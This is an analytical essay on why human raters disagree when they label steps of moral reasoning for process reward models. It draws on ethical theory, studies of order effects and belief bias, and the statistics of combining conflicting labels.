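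Aristotle thought that acting well meant acting at the right time, towards the right people and in the right way. A virtue ethicist who follows him would find step 3 incomplete because it covers only whether to tell. A doctor could obey it and still announce the prognosis in a corridor. Other virtue ethicists are more open to rules. Rosalind Hursthouse argues that each virtue supplies one, such as "do what is honest", and she could accept step 3 as a rough guide to what honesty involves.

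The strongest rejection may come from a Confucian. In a 1997 paper, the philosopher Ruiping Fan argued that a Western principle of self-determination is incompatible with an East Asian principle of family-determination. A rater who accepts family-determination would call step 3 false. Daniel Fu-Chang Tsai, writing about medical ethics in 2001, found that Confucian thought sees a person as both autonomous and relational, and he wanted doctors to respect both aspects. He would have reason to call the step incomplete.

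### Applying it to this family

Step 4 is close to a plain fact, and most of the disagreement is about whether it matters. A utilitarian who measures well-being by how people feel would treat the patient's wish mainly as evidence of how she would take the news. One who measures it by whether people get what they want would treat her wish as important in itself, and might also ask how well the family knows it. A virtue ethicist could accept the step but want to know why the family asked, since a doctor should respond differently to a request made in panic than to one based on long knowledge of the patient.

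A Confucian role ethicist could agree that the request is not the patient's own wish and reply that the family is entitled to make it. The *Analects*, the collection of Confucius's sayings, offers some support. When someone praises a son for reporting his father's theft, Confucius answers that among his own people fathers and sons cover for each other, and that doing so is upright. But he also tells children to object gently when their parents are going wrong, and the later Confucian Xunzi put following the Way above following one's father. A Confucian daughter could therefore object to her family's silence without leaving the tradition.

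### Weighing duty against distress

An act utilitarian would say that step 5 weighs the wrong things. She would compare all the effects of telling with all the effects of silence, including those on the family and on other patients' trust in doctors. Two act utilitarians could do this and reach opposite results because they expect different effects. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick observed that most people would not hesitate to lie to an invalid if only a lie could prevent a dangerous shock.

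Kant denied that duties can conflict. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, he allowed only that the grounds for two duties can conflict, in which case the stronger ground prevails. A strict Kantian might therefore agree that the doctor should tell the patient but object to weighing a duty against an amount of distress.

W. D. Ross, who like Kant was a deontologist (someone who thinks some duties don't depend on results), would have no such objection. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* explains, Ross believed in prima facie duties, real duties that can give way to more important ones. He didn't think anyone could usefully write exceptionless rules for what to do overall. Step 5 has the form he recommended, so he would only have to decide whether the weights are right in this case.

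Virtue ethicists also disagree about weighing considerations against each other. John McDowell argued that for a virtuous person some considerations are silenced, meaning they no longer count as reasons. A rater who agrees with him might say that a good doctor doesn't weigh the patient's distress against honesty, though the distress affects how she breaks the news. Another virtue ethicist might accept the weighing and add that the doctor should regret the distress.

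All four raters could still accept step 6, which advises the doctor to ask the patient what she wants to know. The utilitarian could accept it because asking yields useful information with little effort, the Kantian because it consults the patient's own will, and the virtue ethicist because it is tactful. The Confucian might accept it if the family is present.

### Does a consideration have a fixed force?

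Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of moral particularism, objects more generally to judging considerations one at a time. Particularists deny that moral thought depends on principles. PhilPapers' *moral particularism* summarises Dancy's argument that a feature that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason on the opposite side. In one of his examples, someone who has borrowed a book normally has a reason to return it to the lender, but not if she learns that the lender stole it from a library.

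Distress could work the same way. The prospect of distress normally counts in favour of silence, but suppose the patient would feel grief at leaving her children, and would want to feel it and share it with them. A particularist could say that distress of this kind is no reason for silence, not even a weak one that honesty outweighs. Ross denied that there are useful exceptionless rules about what to do overall, while Dancy also doubts that there are rules about what counts for or against an act.

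Critics reply that some considerations seem to count the same way in every case. For example, it is hard to think of a case in which an animal's suffering is no reason against the act that causes it. They add that the reasons in Dancy's examples depend on deeper ones. The borrower had a reason to return the book to the lender because it belonged to the lender, and the same rule about respecting ownership now requires her to take it to the library.

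Someone who believes in moral principles can also write the exceptions into the rule, as step 3 does with "unless they have said they do not want to know". A particularist would answer that no list of exceptions is complete. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, particularists think an act's moral status always depends on how its features combine in context. On that view, step 3 is false however carefully someone words it, though telling this patient may still be right.

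Particularism does not rule out step labels, because neither a rater nor a process reward model has to give "sparing her distress" the same value in every case. But the model can misjudge a new case in which the words are similar and the consideration has a different force. A rater who marks steps in order may also judge one too early. If a later step revealed that the patient had already settled her affairs, the loss of planning time in step 2 would matter much less than it first appeared.

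### How many philosophers hold each theory

Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. One question, listed in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, was "Normative ethics: consequentialism, virtue ethics, or deontology?" Consequentialists judge acts only by their results, and utilitarianism is the best-known version of their view. About 37% of respondents accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism.

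These percentages add up to 100, but they don't describe three separate groups, because respondents could endorse more than one theory, choose an alternative view or decline to take a side. If each philosopher had held exactly one theory in these proportions, two picked at random would have shared a theory only about a third of the time. Endorsing more than one theory raises that chance, and answers outside the three lower it.

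The question is also too coarse to predict how a philosopher would label a step. Ross and Kant both count as deontologists, yet they would probably disagree about the form of step 5. A Confucian role ethicist would have to choose virtue ethics or an alternative view. Such respondents are rare in the sample anyway, since the philosophers came mainly from North America, Europe and Australasia (Daily Nous, *What Philosophers Believe*).

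### The same philosopher in a different order

Raters can also disagree with themselves. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this with variants of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a man in front of the boxcar. Many people approve of flipping the switch but not of pushing the man. One justification for this difference is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming someone as a side effect.

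Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave such cases in different orders to philosophers and two comparison groups, and found similar order effects in all three. People who read Push first were more likely to rate the two cases as equally good or bad. Near the end, participants also said whether killing as a means was better than, worse than or the same as killing as a side effect. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that the order of the cases affected philosophers' answers but not other people's.

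| Study and group | Answer | Switch first | Push (or a variant) first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, philosophers | Endorsed double effect | 62% | 46% |
| 2012, philosophers, with a second pair of cases also reordered | Endorsed double effect | 70% | 28% |
| 2012, philosophy PhDs specialising or competent in ethics, both pairs reordered | Endorsed double effect | 62% | 29% |
| 2015, philosophers | Endorsed double effect | 59% | 62% |
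| 2015, professors specialising in ethics | Rated the two cases the same | 26% | 56% |

Each philosopher saw the cases in only one order, so the researchers did not observe anyone changing an answer. But they assigned the orders at random, so the groups should have started with similar views. Sampling error aside, a gap of 42 percentage points means that at least 42% of the philosophers would have answered differently in the other order. The true share could be higher, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. This instability within raters can make two people disagree even if they hold the same theory.

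Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, repeated the test with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Order again affected judgments about the cases, by about the same amount in both groups. But its effect on philosophers' endorsement of double effect did not replicate, as the table shows. There is therefore much better evidence that order changes how philosophers judge cases than that it changes their principles.

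The 2015 study also tested the effect of wording. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless officials act. Some participants chose between saving 200 people for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Others read the same options described by how many people would die. In the first scenario participants saw, which was either this one or a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers took the gamble when the options were described by how many would be saved, and 79% took it when they were described by how many would die. The figures for non-philosophers were 43% and 83%.

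Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but the effects were no smaller. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue or said they already had a stable opinion.

In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini finds the 2012 result puzzling because philosophers know these cases well, so most should have reported the opinion they already held, whatever order they read the cases in. She suspects that those who shifted had no settled opinion and gave a passing reaction, which is different from the considered judgments philosophers use to build theories. The 2015 answers about stable opinions count against this explanation, though people may misjudge how stable their opinions are. Even if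 Rini is right, raters who label steps in a language model's new arguments will rarely have considered judgments about them and will often have to rely on first reactions.

Some order effects may also be reasonable, because a rater can learn something from one case that applies to the next. A rater who has just read about a doctor whose silence ruined a patient's last months might notice a danger in the diagnosis case that she would otherwise have missed. Her label would still depend on the order in which she read the cases.

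Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. Overall, framing affected both groups, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Of the five effects, only the one in a "saved or die" scenario clearly affected the philosophers. Laypeople also responded to a simpler change, in which a question about diverting a shark mentioned either the five swimmers that diverting it would save or the fisherman it would kill. Philosophers seemed to resist this effect, but Wiegmann conceded that their advantage would not be statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

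These findings make it harder to distinguish rater error from principled disagreement. A rater who seems to be dissenting on principle when she marks step 5 unsound might have cited a different principle if she had read other cases first. Having her rate the step again after different cases might reveal this, but asking for her reasons won't. A team can also randomise the order of cases for each rater so that a shared order doesn't push everyone's labels the same way.

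### Labels relative to a theory

If raters disagree because they hold different theories, a team could ask them whether a step is sound according to a named theory. Experts wrote the theory-specific rubrics for *MoReBench* in a similar way. People can make such judgments without endorsing the theory. For example, the philosopher Joseph Raz pointed out that a meat-eater can tell a vegetarian friend not to eat a dish because it contains meat.

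Suppose a model replaces step 5 with this one: "Telling her will cause some weeks of distress but give her months to plan, so it does more good than silence." A Kantian could agree that this is decent utilitarian reasoning, or object that even by utilitarian standards it leaves out the family. Either way, she could deny that it is good reasoning, because she thinks what the doctor owes the patient doesn't depend on weighing benefits against harms. If she can only label the step as sound or not, she has to choose which of these judgments to record.

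Framework-relative labels can therefore separate disagreement about a theory from disagreement about how to apply it. If a Kantian and a utilitarian both judge the new step by utilitarian standards and still differ, their own moral theories can't be the whole explanation. One of them may have made a mistake, or they may expect different effects. The labels would also let a team train a model to reason consistently within a theory a user asks for.

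Raters who are told to judge a step as Kantians can still disagree about whether a doctor may stay silent until the patient asks. A team could use narrower names, such as "act utilitarian who measures well-being by how people feel", but fewer raters would be qualified to apply them and the team would need more labels. Labelling six steps under four theories takes 24 labels, and splitting each theory in two raises that to 48.

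Arguments that combine theories are even harder to judge. The original step 5 weighs a duty based on respect against a patient's suffering. A strict Kantian may reject it as Kantian reasoning, and an act utilitarian may reject it as utilitarian reasoning, so it could fail under both theories even if most people find it sensible. The step would be acceptable under Ross's theory, but this matters only if the team included that theory. Huang and colleagues found that such mixtures are common in models' reasoning.

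Much ordinary moral reasoning doesn't rely on a named theory. Someone might argue that the doctor should tell the patient about her illness because her brother had the same illness, his doctors told him, and he was glad. A rater can judge whether the two cases are alike without knowing which theory would justify the comparison, and a particularist would say the rater doesn't need one. If a team discards steps that fit no theory, its reward model will learn only from arguments that resemble those in textbooks.

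Most users will ask whether the doctor should tell the patient without naming a theory. A model trained on framework-relative labels could describe what a utilitarian and a Kantian would each advise, but its developers would still have to choose which theory's scores to reward when the model gives its own advice. The developers could also ask raters whether they themselves accept the step. The answers would provide the missing judgment, but they would also bring back the disagreement that framework-relative labels leave out.

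## Experiments on whether agreeing with the conclusion changes the verdict on a step

Raters deciding whether to accept a step can usually tell what the argument will conclude. By step 3 of the diagnosis case, it is fairly clear that the doctor will not keep the secret. Raters who dislike that outcome may judge the steps leading to it more harshly.

If agreeing with the conclusion changed a rater's verdict on a step, that would be a case of belief bias. Psychologists have studied this bias since the 1920s, mostly with syllogisms, which are short formal arguments with two premises and a conclusion. They often call it myside bias when the belief is a moral or political opinion.

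### Logic against belief

*On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) set out the design that most later studies follow. Students decided whether a conclusion had to be true if the premises were. In one example, the premises are that nothing addictive is cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is hard to believe. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, because the premises could be true even if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things. But this second conclusion is obviously true, so it is tempting to accept the argument.

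Crossing validity with believability gives four kinds of argument. The table shows how often students accepted each.

| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

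In the three experiments, a believable conclusion raised acceptance by about 65, 39 and 50 percentage points, averaged over valid and invalid arguments. Validity raised it by only about 19, 35 and 36 points. The same calculation from Unsworth and Medin's table gives a belief effect of 16 points for Korean students and 13 for American students, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the materials.

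Believing the conclusion affected verdicts most when the argument was invalid. Evans and colleagues suggest that people may check the logic only when they dislike the conclusion. Another possibility is that people accept a conclusion if it is merely compatible with the premises. In the third experiment, the instructions stressed that the conclusion had to follow from the passage alone, but students still accepted two-thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

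In the second experiment, 48 students explained their verdicts on a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion. Of the 29 who accepted it, 24 mentioned both premises. Of the 19 who rejected it, only 1 mentioned both premises, and 14 brought up something irrelevant. The pattern was weaker in the third experiment, and some explanations were probably rationalisations.

### When people disagree about the conclusion

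Almost everyone believes that cigarettes are addictive, so that belief pushes everyone's verdict in the same direction. On a moral question, raters may hold different beliefs, which can push their verdicts in different directions. Suppose two raters judge equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments, accept them at the rates in the second experiment, and otherwise reach their verdicts independently. They would agree about 65% of the time when they share a view of the conclusion and 48% when they don't. Some of the agreement between raters who share a view is mistaken, since two raters who both believe the conclusion would both accept an invalid argument 44% of the time.

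In *My point is valid, yours is not* (2018), Vladimíra Čavojová and colleagues tested whether people's views on abortion affect how they judge the logic of arguments about it. They asked 387 people in Slovakia and Poland, mostly university students, for their views and then gave them 36 syllogisms, some neutral and some with a conclusion on one side of the abortion debate. Participants had trouble accepting valid arguments that opposed their view and rejecting invalid arguments that supported it. According to a summary by Jarrett, editor of the British Psychological Society's Research Digest, quoted on the blog Liberal England (2018), the effect was modest but statistically significant and seemed stronger among people with more pro-life attitudes.

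*(Ideo)Logical Reasoning* (Gampa, Wojcik et al., 2019) found the same pattern among American liberals and conservatives in three studies. In the first, 924 visitors to a psychology website judged 16 syllogisms, such as one concluding that marijuana should be illegal because all dangerous drugs should be illegal and marijuana is dangerous. The odds ratio for the interaction between the participant's ideology and the argument's was 1.49. A ratio of 1 would mean that the argument's ideology affected liberals' and conservatives' judgments in the same way. Participants still judged 73% of the arguments correctly.

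The other two studies used more conversational arguments. One had 1,489 participants, and the other had 1,109 from a nationally representative sample that left out moderates. On a six-point scale from confidently unsound to confidently sound, the same combined effect was 0.16 in the first study and 0.08 in the second. Gampa and colleagues call the effects modest. In the representative sample, participants' ideology clearly affected their ratings only when the conclusion was conservative.

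Aspernäs and colleagues (2023) gave political and non-political syllogisms to a nationally representative sample of 1,005 people in Sweden. The political syllogisms covered eight issues, and the correct answer favoured the left in some and the right in others. Participants did better when the correct answer favoured their own side, particularly on asylum, climate change, gender-neutral education and the marketisation of schools. Political orientation did not predict accuracy on the non-political syllogisms, so neither side was worse at logic in general. Aspernäs told PsyPost that ideology seems to interfere with logic on both the left and the right (*New research demonstrates that political ideology can taint logical reasoning*, 2022).

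### Training, ability and money

Before the second study by Gampa and colleagues, every participant took a short logic lesson with four practice arguments and immediate feedback. They then judged only 53% of the political arguments correctly and still showed the bias. Since the study had no group without the lesson, it can't show whether the bias would have been larger without it. In the abortion study, students who had previously studied logic were more biased than the others, but they had chosen to study it and may have differed in other ways.

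Better evidence comes from three experiments in which people evaluated a news-style article about a study for or against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law. Solving scientific reasoning problems first reduced people's bias only if they were also told to use the same skills on the article. A team training raters could pair practice in logic with a reminder to apply it to each step.

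Keller and colleagues (2023) found in *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning* that paying people for correct answers didn't reduce the bias, so higher pay alone may not solve the problem.

*Ideological belief bias with political syllogisms* (2020) found that people who were more inclined to reflect were no more biased, contrary to some researchers' suggestion that better reasoners use their skill to defend their own side. In Sweden, analytical thinking went with higher accuracy on all the syllogisms among people on the left, but among people on the right it did so only when the syllogism was non-political or the correct answer favoured the left. *Mind over bias*, a preregistered British study in which 504 people rated news messages, found that reflection probably has only a small relationship with bias, and on political topics is more likely to go with less bias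 than with more. Selecting raters for reasoning ability should improve their accuracy, but it won't reliably make them impartial.

### Poor judgment or a different threshold

A rater might accept more arguments for her own side because she is worse at spotting their flaws, or because she demands less of them. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that each argument gives the rater an impression of strength, and that she accepts the argument if this impression is above her threshold. In the simplest version, her ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones is

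d′ = z(share of valid arguments accepted) − z(share of invalid arguments accepted)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Her threshold is minus the average of the two z values. For the second experiment by Evans and colleagues, the pooled figures give a d′ of 0.67 for believable conclusions and 1.43 for unbelievable ones, with thresholds of −0.75 and 0.41. By this calculation, students demanded less of arguments with believable conclusions and were also worse at judging them.

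Trippas, Pennycook and colleagues (2015), in *Better but still biased*, likewise describe two effects of belief: people are generally readier to accept believable conclusions, and they reason harder about unbelievable ones. They found that a tendency to think analytically explained why more able people show the second effect more strongly. Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) challenged the evidence for two effects, arguing from people's confidence ratings that the simple formula makes the wrong assumptions and that belief changes only the threshold.

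This matters for step labels because a shifted threshold is easier to correct than a missed flaw. A rater who is merely stricter with conclusions she dislikes may still rank the steps of such arguments correctly, and a team could adjust for her strictness, but no adjustment can recover a flaw she never noticed.

### From syllogisms to moral arguments

Moral arguments are rarely syllogisms, and phrasing a syllogism in even slightly more ordinary language changes the task. In one conversational argument from Gampa and colleagues' study, a judge believes that people have the right to end the life of any living thing that is not a person, and that a fetus is a person. She concludes that nobody has the right to end the life of a fetus. Strictly, this doesn't follow, because her rule covers only things that are not persons. But many listeners would assume that she meant to protect persons, and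 it would be harsh to call that a failure of logic.

Belief may matter more for everyday arguments, such as those on social media, than for syllogisms. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Deans-Browne and Singmann asked people how far they believed eight claims, then had them rate good and bad arguments about those claims. Prior belief affected the ratings more than the quality of the argument did. The entry *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role on perceived argument* in FORRT's online record of replications lists one successful replication. *Logical ability and motivational mechanisms in argument evaluation* compared the two kinds of task with 138 participants and found a stronger myside bias for informal arguments.

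*Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2023) also applied signal detection to such arguments, after reducing the ratings to two categories. People were better at telling good arguments from bad when they believed the claim more strongly, the reverse of the pattern in the syllogisms. Deans-Browne and Singmann suspect that this result depends on the assumptions of the analysis. It is therefore unclear whether raters of moral arguments would be worst at finding flaws in those for their own side.

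Some moral steps nearly amount to the conclusion, so there is hardly any inference to judge separately. An example is step 5 of the diagnosis case, which claims that the duty to tell outweighs sparing the patient distress. A rater who rejects the conclusion because she would weigh the two differently is not showing belief bias when she rejects step 5. Steps that apply a rule, such as step 4, are better for detecting this bias.

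### How two raters could split on step 4

Step 4 is the claim that the family's request does not express a wish by the patient not to know. Suppose two raters agree that a step like this is sound only if the case establishes that the rule applies. The first rater agrees with step 6, that the doctor should ask the patient what she wants to know and tell her. This rater finds step 4 obviously true and doesn't check it further. The second rater thinks the doctor should honor the family's request, so she examines step 4 more closely. She notices that the patient may have separately refused to be told, and marks the step unsound.

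A similar argument for the opposite conclusion could show why the raters disagree. In this version, the rule is that doctors should stay silent unless the patient has asked to know. The patient's sister wants the doctor to tell the patient, and step 4 says that the sister's request does not express the patient's own wish. The argument has the same gap, since the patient may have asked separately, but its conclusion is that the doctor should stay silent. If the first rater now finds the gap and the second misses it, each is checking carefully only when she dislikes the conclusion.

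This would look like principled disagreement in the labels, because it would match the raters' moral views and probably recur if they labelled the step again. Both raters could also defend their verdicts, and the objection to step 4 is a good one. But the rater who missed the gap might change her label once someone pointed it out, whereas a disagreement over how much weight to give the patient's distress could persist however long the raters discussed it.

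Letting a conclusion influence the verdict on a step is not always irrational. *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation* offers a probabilistic model in which myside bias is justified under certain conditions. A simpler point from probability theory is that the premises of a valid argument can't all be true if its conclusion is false, so

probability that all the premises are true ≤ probability that the conclusion is true

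A rater who gives the conclusion a 20% chance of being right must give the premises no more than a 20% chance of all being right. If "sound" requires acceptable premises, her doubt about the conclusion entitles her to doubt at least one of them. That doubt gives her no reason to deny that the conclusion follows from the premises, though it may be a reason to check the inference again.

### What might reduce the effect

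A team could hide the conclusion until raters have labelled the earlier steps. Raters would then have the same information as a process reward model has when it scores a step. The syllogism experiments can't test this remedy, because participants have to see the conclusion to judge whether it follows. Lambell, Evans and Handley (1999), in *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task*, note that in the 1983 explanations, belief had most influence on people who mentioned the conclusion first, while those who started from the premises reasoned better. They designed an experiment to direct people's attention to either the conclusion or the premises, which is different from hiding the conclusion. The remedy is plausible, though raters would often guess the conclusion.

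Showing raters the steps one at a time, and locking each label before the next step appears, is a practical way to hide the conclusion. This method also seems untested for moral arguments. Cases a rater had read earlier could still influence the labels, as they influenced philosophers' verdicts on trolley problems.

There is more evidence on asking separate questions about premises and inferences, but it is discouraging. Researchers have repeatedly told participants to assume the premises and judge only whether the conclusion follows, and belief bias persisted. They seem not to have tested whether the bias shrinks when people can also record that they reject a premise. A rater who can object to the rule in step 3 may feel less need to protest by marking step 4 unsound.

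A rater's answers about premises might still depend on her view of the conclusion. PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* describes studies in which people on both sides of debates about sex work and abortion said that harm was central to their position. Their general concern about harm did not predict their attitudes to either issue, but their concern for fairness and purity did. Further experiments found signs that people use moral arguments strategically. Separate questions would therefore show where a rater objects, but would not always reveal her reason.

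The remaining remedy is to pair arguments for opposite conclusions, which researchers have tested thoroughly as a way to measure bias. In one task described in *Myside bias*, participants state their view on legal abortion and then grade a set of paragraphs that includes a one-sided argument for each side. A team could give raters matched moral arguments in the same way and compare how often each rater accepts equally good steps on the two sides. The pairs in AMAeval and the opposing essays in *MoReBench* have a similar structure, but neither team used them to compare raters who held different moral views. These designs don't show whether seeing both arguments makes a rater fairer.

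A team could also use the bias by asking people to check arguments they disagree with. Gampa proposes this in *When political ideology undermines logical reasoning*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, because liberals were better at finding flaws in conservative arguments and conservatives in liberal ones. The proposal is untested, and these checkers would also reject some valid arguments. In the second experiment by Evans and colleagues, students rejected 87% of invalid arguments when the conclusion was unbelievable and 34% when it was believable, but they also rejected valid arguments more often when the conclusion was unbelievable (38%, compared with 14%). Checkers should therefore have to name the flaw, so that someone who agrees with the conclusion can see whether it is there.

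## What low agreement does to process reward labels

A process reward model usually learns from raters' step labels but not their reasons. Its training objective determines how conflicting labels affect it.

### The score that fits conflicting labels best

During training, the model gives each step a score p between 0 and 1, which is its estimate of the probability that the step is sound. A loss function measures how badly the score fits the rater's label, and training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. Lambert gives the usual choice, per-step cross-entropy. If y is 1 for "sound" and 0 for "unsound", the loss on one step is

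loss = −[y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

The loss for an argument is the sum of the losses on its steps. When a step is labeled "sound", its loss is 0 if its score is 1 and grows without limit as the score approaches 0.

Now suppose many raters label the same step, and a share q of them call it sound. The average loss is

average loss = −[q × log p + (1 − q) × log(1 − p)]

The slope of this curve is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = q, so the best score is q, the share of raters who call the step sound. Suppose six of ten raters accept step 5 of the diagnosis case, the claim that the duty to tell the patient outweighs sparing them distress. The average loss (using natural logarithms) is 0.67 at a score of 0.6 and 0.98 at a score of 0.9, so the model's loss is lower when its score matches the split than when it strongly favors the majority view.

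Few datasets have ten labels for one step, but the same result holds when each step has one label and the model can't tell some steps apart. The best score for every step in such a group is the share of the group's labels that are "sound". A score for one weighing step therefore partly reflects what raters thought of similar steps in other arguments.

A step can score 0.6 because all the raters are unsure and each would call it "sound" about six times in ten, or because 60% are certain that it is sound and 40% are certain that it is not. More careful reading might resolve the disagreement in the first case but not in the second.

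A third label can help separate doubt from confident disagreement. Lambert describes process reward models that predict "incorrect", "neutral" or "correct", and for these the best scores are the shares of raters who chose each label. If unsure raters choose "neutral", the neutral share will be large when many raters are in doubt, while confident raters who disagree will split between "incorrect" and "correct". This works only if the instructions reserve "neutral" for doubt.

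### Two ways to get 80% agreement

Suppose two raters give the same label to 80% of steps. One explanation is that every step has a correct label and each rater independently gets it wrong with probability e. The raters match when both are right or both are wrong, so

raw agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

For 80% agreement, e is about 0.11, so one rater would label all six steps of the diagnosis case correctly about 49% of the time (0.887^6). If three raters label each step and the majority decides, the error rate per step falls to 3.5%, and all six labels are correct about 81% of the time. With five raters, all six are correct about 93% of the time.

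The other explanation is that nobody makes mistakes, but raters apply different moral standards. About 89% would apply one standard, and the other 11% would apply a standard that gives the opposite label every time. Two raters picked at random would agree when they use the same standard, which again happens 80% of the time.

| | Independent errors | A steady minority |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree on a step | 80% | 80% |
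| One rater gives the same label twice | 80% | 100% |
| One rater's six labels all match the usual standard | 49% | 89% |
| Exactly one of the six departs from it | 37% | 0% |
| Two or more depart from it | 14% | 11% |
| A majority of three departs from it on a given step | 3.5% | 3.5% |

The last row shows why adding raters does not always help. The extra votes remove mistakes in the first case, but in the second they remove a moral view from the training data just as effectively, and the resulting labels look equally clean.

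A minority that rejects every step is unrealistic, since no rater's moral theory requires her to deny that the family has asked for silence. But the same 80% agreement could come from a minority of about 28% that disagrees with the majority on only half of the steps.

Agreement can be much lower on questions about what to do. The raters in the study by Shafiei and colleagues agreed on about two-thirds of their choices. If all the disagreement came from independent errors, each rater would be wrong about 22% of the time, and a majority vote of three raters would get six such judgments all correct only 46% of the time. If it all came from differences in principle, and every dilemma split people in the same proportion, about 22% of people would hold the minority view on each one.

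### Repeat ratings and patterns across steps

On any single step, the two cases produce the same share of dissenting votes. To distinguish them, a team has to look at who dissents. It can ask raters to relabel some steps after a delay, as in the study of medical students' reasons. A dissent that recurs is more likely to be principled.

Patterns across steps provide similar evidence without extra labelling. If errors are independent, a rater who rejects step 3 is no more likely than anyone else to reject step 5. A rater who believes that families should decide might reject both steps, and similar ones in other cases, while accepting statements of fact. Detecting this pattern requires several raters per step and a record of who gave each label. Three anonymous votes per step are not enough, because the rate of agreement already determines how many steps split two to one.

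Neither test is conclusive. A rater who has misunderstood the instructions can make the same mistake every time, even though they would correct it if someone explained the instructions. A rater with sincere principles may still judge inconsistently, as many philosophers did when they read trolley problems in a different order. Teams should therefore also ask consistent dissenters for their reasons.

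Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge pairs of chatbot responses by rating each response from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, by choosing the better one. The preference implied by a student's ratings matched the same student's direct choice 60% of the time. Two different students matched each other 54% of the time on ratings and 59% on direct choices.

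The students thus agreed with themselves hardly more than with each other, which would be surprising if stable differences in values had caused most of the disagreement. But the change of format could also have changed their answers. A student who gave both responses a 4 counted as having no preference, but might have picked one when asked to choose. Also, most of the pairs that caused severe disagreement in one format did not cause it in the other.

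*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) cites several analyses of language data which found that most disagreement comes from systematic causes, not carelessness. These causes include ambiguous wording and missing context, so the finding does not mean most disagreement is principled. The paper did not study steps of moral reasoning.

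### How different treatments change step 5

Suppose again that six of ten raters call step 5 sound. The other four call it unsound because they think protecting a dying person from distress matters more. A team can prepare these ten votes for training in several ways.

When raters disagree about a step, a majority label records only the more common verdict and discards the dissenting votes. A model trained on these labels learns to predict the verdict of a panel's majority rather than that of an individual rater. If 60% of all raters accept a step, the majority of a three-person panel will call it sound 65% of the time, and the majority of a 101-person panel will do so 98% of the time. Using larger panels therefore makes the model's score more confident, even though raters are just as divided. Majority labels on separate steps can also contradict each other.

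*ReARTeR* (2025), a system that answers questions using a search tool, similarly turns shares into yes-or-no labels, but its shares come from completing the reasoning many times, not from human votes. It labels a step 1 if more than half of the completions reach the right answer, and 0 otherwise, so steps with shares of 51% and 99% get the same label.

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a more careful way to combine votes. Their model assumes that each item has one true label and that each rater has her own error rates. The procedure starts with rough estimates of the true labels and uses them to estimate how often each rater is wrong. It then revises the labels, giving more weight to the accurate raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

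Such a model can give a step a different label from the one most raters chose, which is useful when some raters are careless. Suppose two raters who are right 70% of the time call a step sound, and a third who is right 95% of the time calls it unsound. If sound and unsound steps are equally common and the raters' errors are independent, the probability that the step is sound is 22%.

A model that assumes each step has one true label treats disagreement on principle as error. If the four dissenters reject the majority's label on half of all steps, spread evenly over sound and unsound ones, the model will estimate that they are right 50% of the time. It will then give their votes no weight, even on a step where they have noticed a plain factual mistake. If a rater always gave the opposite label to the majority's, the model would treat her "unsound" as evidence that the step is sound.

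A soft label keeps the share of votes, here 0.6, and trains the model towards it. Cross-entropy loss is linear in the label, so this gives the same average loss as training on each of the ten votes separately. Ni and colleagues fine-tuned small language models on shares of raters using squared error instead, which is minimised by the same prediction.

Soft labels preserve the share of raters who dissent, but they also preserve mistakes. If raters make mistakes 11% of the time, a plainly sound step will get a target of about 0.89. Small panels add noise: when 60% of people accept a step, three raters will still be unanimous 28% of the time. A soft label also leaves out why people dissent. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* kept the distribution of moral principles that raters cited. A similar record for step 5 would show whether the four dissenters shared a reason.

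Rater-specific models keep more information. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (Ruiz, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lists several earlier approaches, including one that gives a shared model a separate output for each rater. For step 5, six outputs would ideally be close to 1 and four close to 0. If all ten raters were unsure, all ten would be close to 0.6. Such a model can therefore distinguish doubt from confident disagreement, provided each rater has labelled enough steps. The developers must still decide how to combine the outputs, and therefore whose judgments count.

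The remaining option is to abstain by leaving disputed steps out of training. This is easy because Lambert's sample code gives a special value to text that should not affect the loss, and a team could give disputed steps the same value.

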